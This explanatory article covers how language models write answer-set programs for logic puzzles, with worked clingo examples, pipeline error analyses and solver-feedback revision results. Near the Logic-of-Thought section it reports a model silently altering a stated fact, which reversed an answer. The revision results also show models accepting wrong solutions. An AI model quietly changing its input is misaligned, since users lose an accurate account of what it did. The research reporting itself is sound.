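# Answer-set programs written by language models as checkable reasoning for logic puzzles

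## What is an answer-set program, and how does it represent a logic puzzle?

Answer-set programming (ASP) is a way of stating a problem as logical rules so that a general-purpose program, the solver, can compute its solutions. The programmer specifies what counts as a solution but not how to find one. ASP is based on a definition that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed in 1988. Engineers use it for jobs such as factory scheduling and product configuration, where only a few of the many possible combinations meet every requirement. A logic grid puzzle has the same structure on a small scale. It lists items in several categories and gives clues, and the goal is to find the one matching of the items that fits all the clues.

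A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can write out its reasoning in ordinary prose, called a chain of thought, before answering a puzzle. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* that off-the-shelf models of the time often failed on problems of this type when they used chain of thought, and failed more as the problems grew.

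Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, proposed having a language model translate the puzzle's text into an answer-set program and a solver search for the solution. They found that GPT-3 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, were poor at solving the puzzles directly but surprisingly good at translating them, and that a person could easily correct most of the mistakes. They used the solver clingo, from a group at the University of Potsdam, and most later work uses it too.

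### The puzzle and its program

Ishay and colleagues included one small puzzle in their instructions to the models, with its program, as a worked example. A shop named "Against the Grain" sells handmade furniture. Three employees, Bonita, Yvette and Tabitha, have each made one item. The items cost $225, $275 and $325, and the woods are ash, poplar and sandalwood. No price or wood occurs twice. There are four clues:

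1. Bonita's item costs $325.
2. The poplar item costs more than Yvette's.
3. Tabitha's item costs $50 less than the sandalwood one.
4. The $275 item is either the ash one or Yvette's.

This is the complete program, with some of its variables renamed. Lines that start with a percent sign are comments, which clingo ignores.

```
% the items in each category
employee("Bonita"; "Yvette"; "Tabitha").
price(225; 275; 325).
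wood_type("ash"; "poplar"; "sandalwood").

% one price and one wood for each employee
{match(E,P,W): price(P), wood_type(W)}=1 :- employee(E).

% no repeats
{E=F; P=Q; W=V}=0 :- match(E,P,W), match(F,Q,V),
                           (E,P,W)!=(F,Q,V).

% clue 1
P=325 :- match(E,P,W), E="Bonita".

% clue 2
P>Q :- match(E,P,W), match(F,Q,V),
         W="poplar", F="Yvette".

% clue 3
P=Q-50 :- match(E,P,W), match(F,Q,V),
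            E="Tabitha", V="sandalwood".

% clue 4
{W="ash"; E="Yvette"}=1 :- match(E,P,W), P=275.
```

Every rule ends with a period. The sign `:-` means "if". The part to its left is the rule's head, the part to its right is the body, and a comma in the body means "and". Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so `E` and `F` can stand for any employee, `P` and `Q` for any price, and `W` and `V` for any wood. A number or a name in quotation marks stands for itself.

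The first three rules are facts, which hold unconditionally because they have no body. The semicolons in `price(225; 275; 325).` make it shorthand for three facts, and the three lines together state nine. The prices are unquoted because a clue subtracts 50 from one of them, and clingo can do arithmetic on numbers but not on quoted text.

Next, a choice rule creates the candidate solutions by letting the solver choose among possible facts. The expression `match(E,P,W)` means that employee E made the item that costs P and consists of wood W. The part after the colon works like the condition in mathematical set notation, so the braces hold every `match(E,P,W)` in which P is a price and W is a wood. That makes nine possible facts for each employee, and `=1` requires exactly one of them. With three employees, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 candidates. *Abstract Gringo* (Gebser, Harrison and colleagues,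 2015), the formal specification of clingo's input language, defines a counted set in a rule's head as an abbreviation for a free choice over everything in the braces and a condition on how many facts may be chosen. The free choice alone would allow about 134 million combinations, because each of the 27 possible `match` facts could be in or out, and the condition reduces these to 729.

Many of the 729 candidates give two employees the same price or the same wood. The rule against repeats requires that none of the three equations in its braces hold between any two different `match` facts. That leaves 36 candidates. Schrader and colleagues give (n!)^(m−1) as the number of ways to match the items in a puzzle with m categories of n items each, before any clue applies. Here that is (3!)² = 36.

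The rule for Bonita's price has a comparison as its head, `P=325`, and this needs some explanation. A rule demands that its head hold whenever its body holds. If the head is an ordinary fact, the solver can meet the demand by adding that fact to the solution. It can't do this with a comparison. Once a number replaces P, the comparison is simply true or simply false, and no rule can change which. Take a candidate in which Bonita's item is ash and costs $275. For that candidate the rule comes down to this:

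```
275=325 :- match("Bonita",275,"ash").
```

The body holds and the head cannot, so the candidate breaks the rule and drops out. The rule therefore acts as a constraint: it removes every candidate in which a stated combination of facts holds. Programmers more often write a constraint with nothing at all to the left of the sign, and clue 1 would then look like this:

```
:- match("Bonita",P,W), P!=325.
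```

In words, Bonita's item must not have a price other than 325. Both versions remove the same candidates because, in the specification by Gebser and colleagues, a comparison in a head translates into true or false, and a rule with false as its head is a constraint. Putting the comparison in the head keeps the rule closer to the English wording of the clue.

Clue 1 reduces the 36 candidates to 12. The rule for clue 2 looks up two `match` facts, one for the poplar item and one for Yvette's, and compares their prices. Six candidates survive it. It also settles something that the clue only implies, namely that Yvette did not make the poplar item. If she had, both lookups would find the same fact, and the head would require a price to be greater than itself. Clue 3 works in the same way and leaves two candidates:

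- Bonita $325 sandalwood, Tabitha $275 poplar, Yvette $225 ash
- Bonita $325 poplar, Yvette $275 sandalwood, Tabitha $225 ash

The rule for clue 4 decides between them. Its braces contain comparisons, so the solver has nothing to choose and only counts how many are true. Exactly one of the statements "the wood is ash" and "the employee is Yvette" must be true of the $275 item. Neither is true if that item is Tabitha's and poplar, but one is true if it is Yvette's and sandalwood. Ishay and colleagues also allow a weaker form without braces, `W="ash"; E="Yvette"`, which requires at least one of the two. Both forms give the same solution here, though the counted form is the stricter reading of "either ... or".

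ASP programmers call this way of building a program generate-define-test. The choice rule generates candidates, and the constraints test them. In between there may be rules that define helper concepts for the tests to use. This puzzle is simple enough to need none, but someone who expected many clues about prices might add one:

```
cheaper(E,F) :- match(E,P,W), match(F,Q,V), P<Q.
```

The head of this rule is an ordinary fact, so the rule adds a `cheaper` fact for every pair of employees whose prices satisfy the rule's condition, and it removes nothing. Later constraints can refer to these facts.

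### Which sets of facts are answer sets

So far, "solution" has meant a candidate that satisfies all the constraints. Under ASP's exact and stricter definition, a solution must satisfy every rule and contain only facts that the rules support. Such a set of facts is called an answer set, or stable model.

The extra demand matters because of default negation, the operator `not`. The expression `not b` holds when b cannot be derived. Lifschitz, in *Programming with CLINGO*, a tutorial for beginners, suggests reading it as "there is no evidence that". Whether b can be derived may itself depend on other uses of `not`, and so the definition has to deal with circles. The clingo manual, *guide 2.0*, has a two-rule program that is nothing but a circle:

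```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
```

*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) defines an answer set in three steps. The first is grounding, which replaces the variables in every rule with constants in all possible ways. The two rules above have no variables, so grounding doesn't change them. The second step takes a candidate set of facts, I, and builds the reduct of the program relative to I by deleting every rule whose body contains `not x` for some x in I, and then deleting the `not` expressions from the remaining rules. The reduct then contains no negation. The third step looks for the reduct's minimal model, a set that satisfies all the reduct's rules and has no smaller subset that also does. If this minimal model is I, then I is an answer set.

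We assume that any fact missing from the candidate is false, then check whether the remaining rules produce exactly the facts in the candidate. Two possible facts give four candidates to check.

| Candidate I | Reduct | Minimal model of the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | `a.` `b.` | {a, b} | no |
| {a} | `a.` | {a} | yes |
| {b} | `b.` | {b} | yes |
| {a, b} | no rules | empty | no |

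For the candidate {a}, the test deletes the second rule because it contains `not a` and a is in the candidate. The first rule contains `not b`, and b is absent, so the rule stays and becomes the fact `a.` The minimal model is then {a}, which matches the candidate, so {a} passes. The candidate {a, b} fails because the test deletes both rules, leaving no way to derive either fact.

Another example from *guide 2.0* shows how answer sets differ from models in ordinary logic. The program with the rules `a :- b.` and `b :- a.` contains no negation, so its reduct is always the program itself. In ordinary logic, {a, b} is a model of this program, but it is not an answer set, because a and b can be derived only from each other and the empty set is a smaller model.

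The puzzle's program uses default negation through its choice rule, even though the word `not` never appears in it. According to *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (2020), a choice rule `{a} :- B` stands for two rules, `a :- B, not a'` and `a' :- B, not a`, where a' is a new symbol. Without B, and with b in place of a', these are the two rules of the program in the table. The fact b means that a was left out, so one answer set includes a and the other leaves it out. In the puzzle, each of the 27 possible `match` facts has its own pair of rules like this.

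A constraint cannot support a fact. The rule for clue 1 doesn't assign Bonita a $325 item; it only eliminates candidates in which her item has another price, and the choice rule has to generate the one that remains. Without the choice rule, there would be no `match` facts, so the body of every clue rule would be false and no clue would be violated. The program would still have an answer set, but it would contain only the nine opening facts.

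Adding a constraint to a program can therefore only remove answer sets or leave them unchanged. Schrader and colleagues rely on this property when they test programs clue by clue. The property doesn't hold for rules in general, because, as Eiter and colleagues note, a new rule can give a program new answer sets and can undo conclusions that held in all of its previous answer sets.

### How clingo finds the solution

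Checking every set of facts against the definition is feasible for two facts but quickly becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. Clingo finds answer sets more efficiently by combining two programs, gringo, which grounds the rules, and clasp, which searches for answer sets of the grounded program.

Gringo works upward from the program's facts rather than substituting every constant for every variable, which would produce nonsense such as `match(225,"ash","Bonita")` and in some programs would never end. *On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming* (Kaminski and Schaub, 2021) describes this process. The grounder keeps a list of everything that could turn out true, starting with the facts. Whenever the list contains what a rule's body needs, the grounder writes out that instance of the rule and adds its head to the list. It stops when nothing new appears.

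For the puzzle, the list starts with the nine facts. Gringo uses the three `employee` facts to instantiate the choice rule, which adds the 27 possible `match` facts, and then uses these to instantiate the rules for the clues. It also evaluates the comparisons. The rule for clue 1 has nine instances, one for each price and wood that Bonita's item might have. In three of them the price is 325, which makes the head true, so gringo can drop them because they can never exclude anything. The other six become constraints. Clue 3 pairs nine possible facts about Tabitha with nine about the sandalwood item. Of the 81 combinations, 18 have prices that differ by $50 in the right direction, and the other 63 are forbidden.

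The order of the rules does not affect a program's answer sets, so the clues could come first and the list of employees last. Kaminski and Schaub note that a different order can produce a different ground program, because gringo simplifies rules as it reads them, but the ground programs all have the same answer sets. Each clue's rule can therefore be placed next to its clue, and a reader doesn't have to keep track of what has run before it, as they would in a language such as Python.

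Clasp then searches the ground program. According to Potassco, the Potsdam group's collection of ASP software, clasp's main method is conflict-driven nogood learning, which had already been very successful in programs that test whether logical formulas can be true. Roughly, the solver assumes that some possible fact is true, works out what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it traces which assumptions caused it, records that combination as a "nogood" to avoid trying it again, and backs up.

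The puzzle is small enough that we can follow such a search by hand, though clasp may well guess in a different order. We can start by assuming that Tabitha's item is ash and costs $275. Bonita's costs $325, so Yvette's must cost $225. The sandalwood item costs $50 more than Tabitha's, so it is Bonita's, which leaves poplar for Yvette. But the poplar item must cost more than Yvette's, so the assumption leads to a contradiction and becomes a nogood. Tabitha's item can't cost $275 in any other wood either, because the $275 item must be either ash or Yvette's. Tabitha's must therefore cost $225. Yvette's then costs $275 and is the sandalwood one. The poplar item must cost more than $275, so it is Bonita's, and Tabitha's is ash.

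Clingo stops at the first answer set it finds unless the user asks for more. According to the Potassco user guide, adding the number 0 to the command line makes it compute all of them. For a puzzle that is supposed to have only one solution, computing them all shows whether there is a second. If a program has no answer set, clingo reports it as unsatisfiable.

The program for "Against the Grain" has exactly one answer set. It contains the nine opening facts and three more:

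```
match("Tabitha",225,"ash")
match("Yvette",275,"sandalwood")
match("Bonita",325,"poplar")
```

Clingo prints these facts without reasons, though other tools can reconstruct the reasons from the rules. Anyone can check the facts against the text of the puzzle. Each price and each wood occurs once. Bonita's item costs $325, as clue 1 requires. The poplar item costs $325, more than Yvette's at $275, which satisfies clue 2. Tabitha's item costs $225, which is $50 less than the $275 sandalwood item, as clue 3 requires. The $275 item is Yvette's and is not ash, so exactly one half of clue 4 is true.

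## How does a language model turn a puzzle's text into a program?

Computer programs could translate some logic puzzles into ASP before large language models existed. *Solving puzzles described in English by automated translation to answer set programming* (Baral and Dzifcak, 2012) describes a system trained on example clues to build the logical meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. The system worked only on clues that people had first put into simplified English by hand.

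Mitra and Baral (2015), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Logic Grid Puzzles*, objected that the meanings of words change too much from puzzle to puzzle for a learned dictionary to be of much use. Their own system, LOGICIA, read clues in their original wording, though it still needed a ready-made list of the categories and items. The two researchers defined a fixed stock of relations for it in ASP, such as "greater than" and "belongs together with". Statistical models then picked out which of these relations a clue expressed and which items it connected. In a puzzle about a spa, the clue that Hannah paid more than Teri's client became this pair of rules:

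```
clue1 :- greaterThan(hannah,1,C,1,2), sameTuple(C,1,teri,3).
:- not clue1.
```

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for the categories clients, prices and masseuses. The fact `clue1` holds if Hannah paid more than some client C whose masseuse was Teri. The constraint removes every candidate in which `clue1` does not hold.

LOGICIA solved 71 of 100 test puzzles. It could not express a clue outside its set of relations, such as one that compares the number of letters in two people's names. Jabrayilzade and Tekir (2020), in *LGPSolver*, later reported 100% accuracy on their puzzle datasets with a system that sorted clues into a few types and applied a handwritten translation to each. High accuracy was therefore possible before large language models, which added the ability to write rules for which nobody had prepared a pattern.

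### From text to program in six steps

Ishay and colleagues found that GPT-3 could not write a correct program for a puzzle without carefully designed prompts. A prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. They divided the work into four steps, each with its own prompt, and added two optional steps that make the result more reliable. Each prompt contains an instruction, two worked examples and the new puzzle, and the model continues the pattern.

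"Against the Grain" was one of the worked examples, so a puzzle from their test set gives a better idea of what the model had to do. Four members of a food club, Isabel, Kurt, Priscilla and Robin, each had a different wine (chianti, port, riesling or shiraz) and paid a different amount ($24, $25, $26 or $27). In shortened form, the clues are:

1. The port drinker paid $1 more than Kurt.
2. Of the people who paid $25 and $24, one was Priscilla and the other had the shiraz.
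3. Of Priscilla and the person who paid $27, one had the chianti and the other the port.
4. Isabel paid $25.

| Step | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Extract constants | the puzzle's text | a list of items, sorted by category |
| Format constants (optional) | the list | the same list in clingo's syntax |
| Choose a predicate | the text and the list | the form that a fact about a match will take |
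| Write the choice rule | the list and the predicate | the opening facts and the choice rule |
| Paraphrase (optional) | the clues | the clues, with one difficult type split up |
| Write the constraints | the text, the list and the predicate | the rule against repeats and the rules for the clues |

The constants are the items the puzzle is about. Sometimes the text doesn't list them, which is why one of the worked examples is the problem of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The program needs the row numbers 1 to 8, but the text never lists them. The food club's puzzle has the opposite difficulty, because its introduction mentions entrées, which are not one of its categories and appear in no clue. In the experiments, however, the dataset supplied the constants, so Ishay and colleagues skipped the extraction step and their accuracy figures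 do not measure it.

Formatting is necessary because clingo cannot do arithmetic on "$25" and would read a bare `Kurt` as a variable. The model turns all the items in a category into whole numbers if it can, and otherwise puts them in quotation marks. According to the prompt, "September 5th" can become 5 if all the dates are in September, but "9:30am" has to remain text. Ishay and colleagues used a model rather than fixed conversion rules because it could handle formats they had not foreseen. One of the worked examples in this prompt mistakenly turns 10:30AM into 10:30PM.

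A predicate is the name of a type of fact together with its slots. For the food club puzzle, it is `match(W,P,D)`, meaning that diner D had wine W and paid P dollars. The model is instructed to use as few predicates as possible while giving every category a slot. Before the predicate, it writes two comments, one that assigns a variable to each category and one that states the predicate's meaning in English.

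For the choice rule, the model no longer sees the puzzle's story. Ishay and colleagues left it out as a distraction, since the rule depends only on the categories. The result has the same form as in "Against the Grain":

```
{match(W,P,D): wine(W), price(P)}=1 :- name(D).
```

The paraphrasing step rewrites clues of the form "of A and B, one is C and the other is D", like clues 2 and 3. Each of these clues takes at least three rules, which Ishay and colleagues thought too hard for GPT-3 to write in one go. So the model first splits the clue into three sentences: A and B are different, A is C or D, and B is C or D. It copies all other clues unchanged.

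In the last step, the model writes the rule against repeats and then translates the clues. This is its translation of clue 3, with shortened comments and renamed variables:

```
% 3.1 Priscilla and whoever paid $27 are different.
D!=E :- match(W,P,D), match(V,Q,E), P=27, E="Priscilla".

% 3.2 Whoever paid $27 had the chianti or the port.
{W="chianti"; W="port"}=1 :- match(W,P,D), P=27.

% 3.3 Priscilla had the chianti or the port.
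{W="chianti"; W="port"}=1 :- match(W,P,D), D="Priscilla".
```

These three rules, together with the rule against repeats, are equivalent to the clue. If two different people each had the chianti or the port, and no wine occurs twice, then one had the chianti and the other had the port. Rule 3.1 is necessary because without it, a candidate in which Priscilla herself paid $27 and had the port would satisfy the other two rules.

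The prompt for this step explains two forms of rule, one with a plain list of comparisons in the head and one with a counted list in braces, as in rules 3.2 and 3.3. The plain form would be enough in principle, but GPT-3 did much better when the prompt also included the counted form. Ishay and colleagues attribute this to the counted form's similarity to English phrases such as "either ... or" and "neither ... nor". They had to delete two clues and their rules from one of the worked examples because GPT-3 could handle only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the prompt and response together.

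In the worked examples, every rule has its clue above it as a comment, so the model copies each new clue as a comment before translating it. The model therefore predicts each rule from text that ends with the relevant clue. Ishay and colleagues explain that the comments help the model gather the meaning before it writes the rule. The comments also let a human reader compare each rule with its clue without going back to the puzzle. But clingo ignores comments, so a correct comment can stand above an incorrect rule. And if the model has paraphrased a clue, the reader has to compare the paraphrase with the original.

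The finished program for the food club has exactly one answer set, and it matches the puzzle's solution. Priscilla had the chianti for $24, Isabel the shiraz for $25, Kurt the riesling for $26 and Robin the port for $27.

### How well the pipeline worked in 2023

Ishay and colleagues tested their pipeline on Mitra and Baral's dataset, which has 50 training and 100 test puzzles. They looked only at the training puzzles while designing the prompts. For comparison, they had the models solve the puzzles directly, with and without two solved examples in the prompt.

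| Method | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| LOGICIA | – | 71% |
| GPT-3 alone, no examples | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-3 alone, two examples | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-4 alone, no examples | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4 alone, two examples | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-3 with ASP | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4 with ASP | 92% | 92% |

GPT-4 solved at most 21% of the test puzzles by itself but 92% with the pipeline. By itself, it did worse with examples than without them, probably because the examples showed only puzzles and solutions, whereas the prompt without examples told it to work step by step. The experiment used versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 current in early 2023, so the gap may not apply to later models.

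Ishay and colleagues also went through the failures on the test puzzles and counted the mistakes at each step.

| Step | GPT-3 mistakes | GPT-4 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting constants | 3 | 1 |
| Paraphrasing | 2 | 4 |
| Constraints: syntax | 3 | 0 |
| Constraints: meaning | 13 | 3 |

Most of GPT-3's mistakes were rules with the wrong meaning. One clue was that the $35,000 structure was 15 square feet smaller than the $29,000 home. GPT-3 wrote `S1=S2+15` instead of `S1=S2-15`, where S1 is the size of the structure and S2 is the size of the home. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the clue that Vasquez would leave sometime after Macdonald, using "less than" instead of "greater than".

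A wrong sign does not stop a program from running, and the result can look perfectly normal. Suppose that the rule for clue 3 of "Against the Grain" had `P=Q+50` in place of `P=Q-50`, so that Tabitha's item cost $50 more than the sandalwood one. The program would still have exactly one answer set:

- Bonita $325 poplar, Tabitha $275 ash, Yvette $225 sandalwood

This arrangement satisfies the other three clues, and nothing in clingo's output would give the mistake away.

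Even some of the mistakes in the syntax row would not have produced an error message. Ishay and colleagues give the example of a clue that the study on the Liberty starts two months after Eunice's project. GPT-3 attached "Eunice" to the wrong variable, and the rule came out like this:

```
M=N+2 :- match(S,M,H), match(T,N,K), S="Eunice", H="Liberty".
```

Clingo would accept this rule, but its body applies only if Eunice's project is the study on the Liberty. In that case, T can also be Eunice, and the head would require a month to be two months later than itself. So the rule excludes Eunice having studied the Liberty, which follows from the clue, but it doesn't enforce the two-month interval.

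Paraphrasing was meant to make translation easier, but it was the largest source of errors for GPT-4, the stronger model, which split up clues that it should have left alone. For example, when given the clue that the conductor working on June 12 was either Greg or the one departing from Buttonwillow, GPT-4 added that Greg was not the June 12 conductor, which the clue doesn't imply.

Most of the failed programs contained only one mistake, and Ishay and colleagues suggested using the pipeline to produce drafts for people to correct. They wrote that a user could save time by checking only the programs that do not have exactly one answer set. The example with the wrong sign shows that this check would miss some mistakes. A program can have a single answer set without being a faithful translation, which is one whose rules mean exactly what the puzzle's text means.

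Schrader and colleagues noticed in 2025 that 26 of the training puzzles were also in the test set, so the prompt designers could have seen about a quarter of the test puzzles beforehand. Even if the pipeline solved all 26, it must have solved 66 of the other 74 with GPT-4 (89%) and 55 with GPT-3 (74%). The duplicates therefore cannot account for much of the gap between the pipeline and the models alone.

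Schrader and colleagues ran the same six prompts with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B solved 61% of the full test set and 57% of the 74 puzzles that remained without the duplicates. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B solved 50% and 51%, respectively. Removing the duplicates made little difference for these models either.

They also tried a simpler prompt, with two examples and some general advice about ASP, and had the model translate the puzzle clue by clue. On the 74 puzzles, this reduced Llama's score from 57% to 31% and Qwen's from 51% to 18%. Much of the pipeline's success evidently came from prompts that people had tailored to this type of puzzle. With the six prompts, Llama scored only 34% and Qwen 28% on GridPuzzles, a different dataset with puzzles of up to four categories and six items each.

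Ishay and colleagues had some success with other types of puzzle after small changes to the prompts. For Sudoku, GPT-3 got everything right except the rule for the 3×3 boxes. It divided the row and column numbers by 3 and dropped the remainder to find which box a cell was in. This works if the numbering starts at 0, but the numbering started at 1, so rows 1 and 2 formed one group and rows 3, 4 and 5 the next. When Ishay and colleagues changed a worked example to number from 0, GPT-3 wrote a correct program.

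The Jobs Puzzle, in which four people hold eight jobs, was harder because much of the necessary information is not in the text. One clue is that the chef's husband is the telephone operator, and the reader is supposed to infer that the chef is a woman and the operator is a man. Ishay and colleagues wrote out such implications by hand before giving the puzzle to GPT-3. The model still got one rule wrong, the rule that two people cannot hold the same job.

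In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) acknowledged that the 2023 pipeline depended on custom prompts and could not recover from mistakes. They found that newer models can write ASP with relatively little guidance, although the first attempt often has flaws. They let the model revise its program after receiving clingo's output.

### Other ways to divide the work

In the six-step pipeline, the model writes everything. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, gave it a much smaller job. GPT-3 translated sentences into facts, and the researchers wrote all the rules themselves. One of their tests used stories about the positions of objects. GPT-3 turned "C is above D at 2 o'clock" and several other wordings of the same relation into the single fact `top_right("C","D")`. A handwritten rule then calculated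 the positions, roughly as follows:

```
location(A,X+DX,Y+DY) :- location(B,X,Y), is(A,R,B),
                         offset(R,DX,DY).
```

If B is at the point (X,Y) and A has relation R to B, the rule computes A's position by adding the offset for R to (X,Y). The offset for "left", for example, is −1 horizontally and 0 vertically. The same rule works for every story, however long the chain of objects, and Yang and colleagues reused it in three of their four main benchmarks.

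This combination answered 99.99% of questions correctly on bAbI, a set of 20 simple types of question about short texts, compared with 86% for GPT-3 using chain of thought. The difference was larger on the stories about positions. The combination scored 93% and chain of thought 35% when the objects in question were five steps apart, though Yang and colleagues tested chain of thought on only 100 stories for each number of steps.

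They then examined 1,000 of the answers about positions and found 108 that disagreed with the dataset. The dataset was wrong in 107 of them, and GPT-3 had mistranslated a sentence in the other. They could trace each disagreement to its source because the facts and rules were separate and readable. GPT-3 made more mistakes on natural-sounding stories about families. In one story, Watt and Celestine asked their mother whether they could play in the pool, and GPT-3 produced a fact that made one child the other's mother.

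This division of labour is safer than having the model write everything, because people can check the rules once and rely on them afterwards. But it suits texts that state facts, and most clues in a logic grid puzzle don't. Even "Bonita's item costs $325" cannot become a `match` fact, because the fact would have to include the wood, which is still unknown. Schrader and colleagues make this point about a similar clue and translate it as a constraint. For the model to write only facts, someone would have to define a set of relations in advance, as Mitra and Baral did, and clues that don't fit those relations again could not be translated.

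Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-of-Thought*, had the model write both rules and facts, but separately. One set of prompts translates the general rules of a puzzle, with examples from other puzzles, and another translates the particular instance, with examples from the same puzzle. One of their puzzles was Hitori, in which the player blackens cells in a grid of numbers until no number occurs twice among the white cells of any row or column. With renamed variables, the rule for rows is:

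```
:- pos(R,C,N), pos(R,D,N), C!=D,
   not black(R,C), not black(R,D).
```

It removes every candidate in which row R has the number N in two different columns and neither cell is black. The translated instance is just a list of facts such as `pos(1,1,8)`, which puts an 8 in the first cell of the first row.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 200 instances each of Sudoku, Hitori and Fillomino, another grid puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved all of them, and DeepSeek-V3 solved between 91% and 100%, depending on the puzzle. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 got none right when solving the grids directly. With the method, GPT-4o scored between 97.5% and 100% on four types of question about moving blocks.

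All the failures that Li and colleagues examined came from translating the instance. In one Sudoku, the last row was `000000059`, with zeros standing for empty cells. The model put the 5 and the 9 in the seventh and eighth columns instead of the eighth and ninth. Another failure involved a question about whether a move was legal. According to the text, an aquamarine block was on the table, and someone then moved it "from the teal block" to a silver one. That move is illegal because the aquamarine block was not on the teal block. The model silently corrected this inconsistency by translating the move as starting from the table, which made the move legal and reversed the answer.

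Separating rules from instances is most useful for puzzles like Sudoku, where thousands of grids share three rules and one careful check of those rules covers them all. Logic grid puzzles share only the choice rule and the rule against repeats. Their clues are new each time and cause most of the difficulty, as the error counts for the six-step pipeline show.

In *Bridging Natural Language and ASP*, Hite, Saud and colleagues (2025) therefore used conventional code instead of a language model to write the constraints. GPT-4o writes the facts and simplifies the clues. A parser then turns each simplified clue into a graph of its meaning, showing for example who did what to whom, and the code builds a constraint from the graph. They state that this guarantees correct syntax as long as the inputs are right. The constraint's meaning can still be wrong, because GPT-4o can change a clue while simplifying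 it and the parser, itself based on a language model, can misread the result. Hite and colleagues demonstrated the system on example puzzles but didn't measure its accuracy on a large test set.

### How the program encodes the question

The solution to a logic grid puzzle is an arrangement, which the answer set already contains, so the program needs no separate question. For problems that come with a specific question, Yang and colleagues have the model translate the question into a fact as well. A question about where A is in relation to B becomes `query(A,B)`. One handwritten rule places B at (0,0), and another compares A's position with B's and derives an `answer` fact. If A is at (−3,0), the answer is "left".

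A program can have several answer sets, which matters for yes-or-no questions because a statement may hold in all, some or none of them. Ishay and Lee distinguish skeptical reasoning, which accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every answer set, from credulous reasoning, which accepts it if it holds in at least one.

Take the question "Is Yvette's item sandalwood?" for the puzzle "Against the Grain". To find out whether this must be so, we can add its negation to the program as a constraint and see whether any solution is left:

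```
:- match("Yvette",P,"sandalwood").
```

This constraint removes every answer set in which Yvette's item is sandalwood, and a constraint cannot create new ones. Any answer set that remained would fit all the clues but give Yvette a different wood. The original program has only one answer set, and her item is sandalwood in it, so none remain. Clingo reports that the program is unsatisfiable, which means the answer is yes.

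Requiring the statement instead of forbidding it tests something weaker:

```
:- match("Yvette",P,W), W!="sandalwood".
```

If an answer set survives this constraint, Yvette's item can be sandalwood, but it need not be. Without clue 4, for example, the puzzle has two solutions. Yvette's item is ash in one and sandalwood in the other, so each of the two constraints would leave one answer set. Running the program once with each constraint distinguishes all the cases:

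| Is there an answer set if sandalwood is forbidden? | Is there one if sandalwood is required? | The statement holds in |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | all answer sets |
| yes | yes | some answer sets |
| yes | no | no answer set |
| no | no | the program has no answer sets |

Anyone who runs only the version with the negation can't detect the case in the last row. If the model has mistranslated a clue so that the program contradicts itself, there is no answer set when sandalwood is forbidden, or when anything else is, so every statement would seem certain.

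Testing a statement by adding it as a fact would also be unsafe. A fact needs no support from other rules, so adding it could produce an answer set containing something the rest of the program doesn't support.

A correct yes-or-no answer is weaker evidence of a faithful translation than a correct arrangement. In the version of "Against the Grain" with the wrong sign in clue 3, the prices of Tabitha's and Yvette's items are swapped. But Yvette's item is still sandalwood, so the test would give the right answer even though the program is wrong.

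## Can the solver's feedback repair a wrong program?

The six-step pipeline ran clingo only once, at the end. But clingo's output often shows that something is wrong, such as when it contains an error message, no answer set, or an arrangement that plainly breaks a clue. A model that sees this output can try again. Researchers have also used the solver earlier, to select training programs for a model and to test rules while the model is still writing.

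### The self-correction loop

Ishay and Lee built a self-correction loop that uses the same prompt for every type of problem. The prompt contains the problem, general instructions and, optionally, a guide to ASP, but no worked examples. The model writes a program and clingo runs it. The model then receives the problem again, with its program and clingo's output, and either writes a complete new version of the program (UPDATE) or accepts the solution (PASS). Its instructions are to pass only when "absolutely sure the output is correct". The loop ends when the model passes a solution or has made ten revisions.

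In one of their examples, six people live in a row of six houses, and 25 clues determine each person's nationality, occupation, type of house and so on. The first program had a choice rule like this for each category:

```
{works_as(H,O): house(H)}=1 :- occupation(O).
```

The rule gives every occupation exactly one house, but it lets two occupations share a house. In clingo's answer set, the person in house 1 was both a lawyer and an architect, and house 3 was a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin. The model chose UPDATE and added the converse rule for each category:

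```
{works_as(H,O): occupation(O)}=1 :- house(H).
```

This time clingo found the correct solution, and the model passed it.

The update also changed the rules for four clues, although those rules were already correct. For example, one clue says the person in the cabin is the mechanic. The first version ruled out a cabin whose occupant is not the mechanic, and the second ruled out a cabin and a mechanic in different houses. The two versions are equivalent here, but someone who had checked the first program would have to check these rules again.

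Clingo stopped at the first answer set in both runs. A second one would have meant that a rule was missing or too weak, but Clingo would not have reported it to the model.

### What revision repairs

Ishay and Lee tested five models in late 2025 on six benchmarks. Two contained logic grid puzzles, and the others covered Sudoku variants, planning and reasoning with exceptions. On average, the first programs gave the right answer for 54.6% of the problems, and the final programs for 78.0%. The last column of the table shows how often a solution the model had accepted was wrong.

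| Model | First program correct | Final program correct | Average revisions | Passed solutions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 0.9 | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 2.0 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 2.2 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 5.4 | 37.3% |

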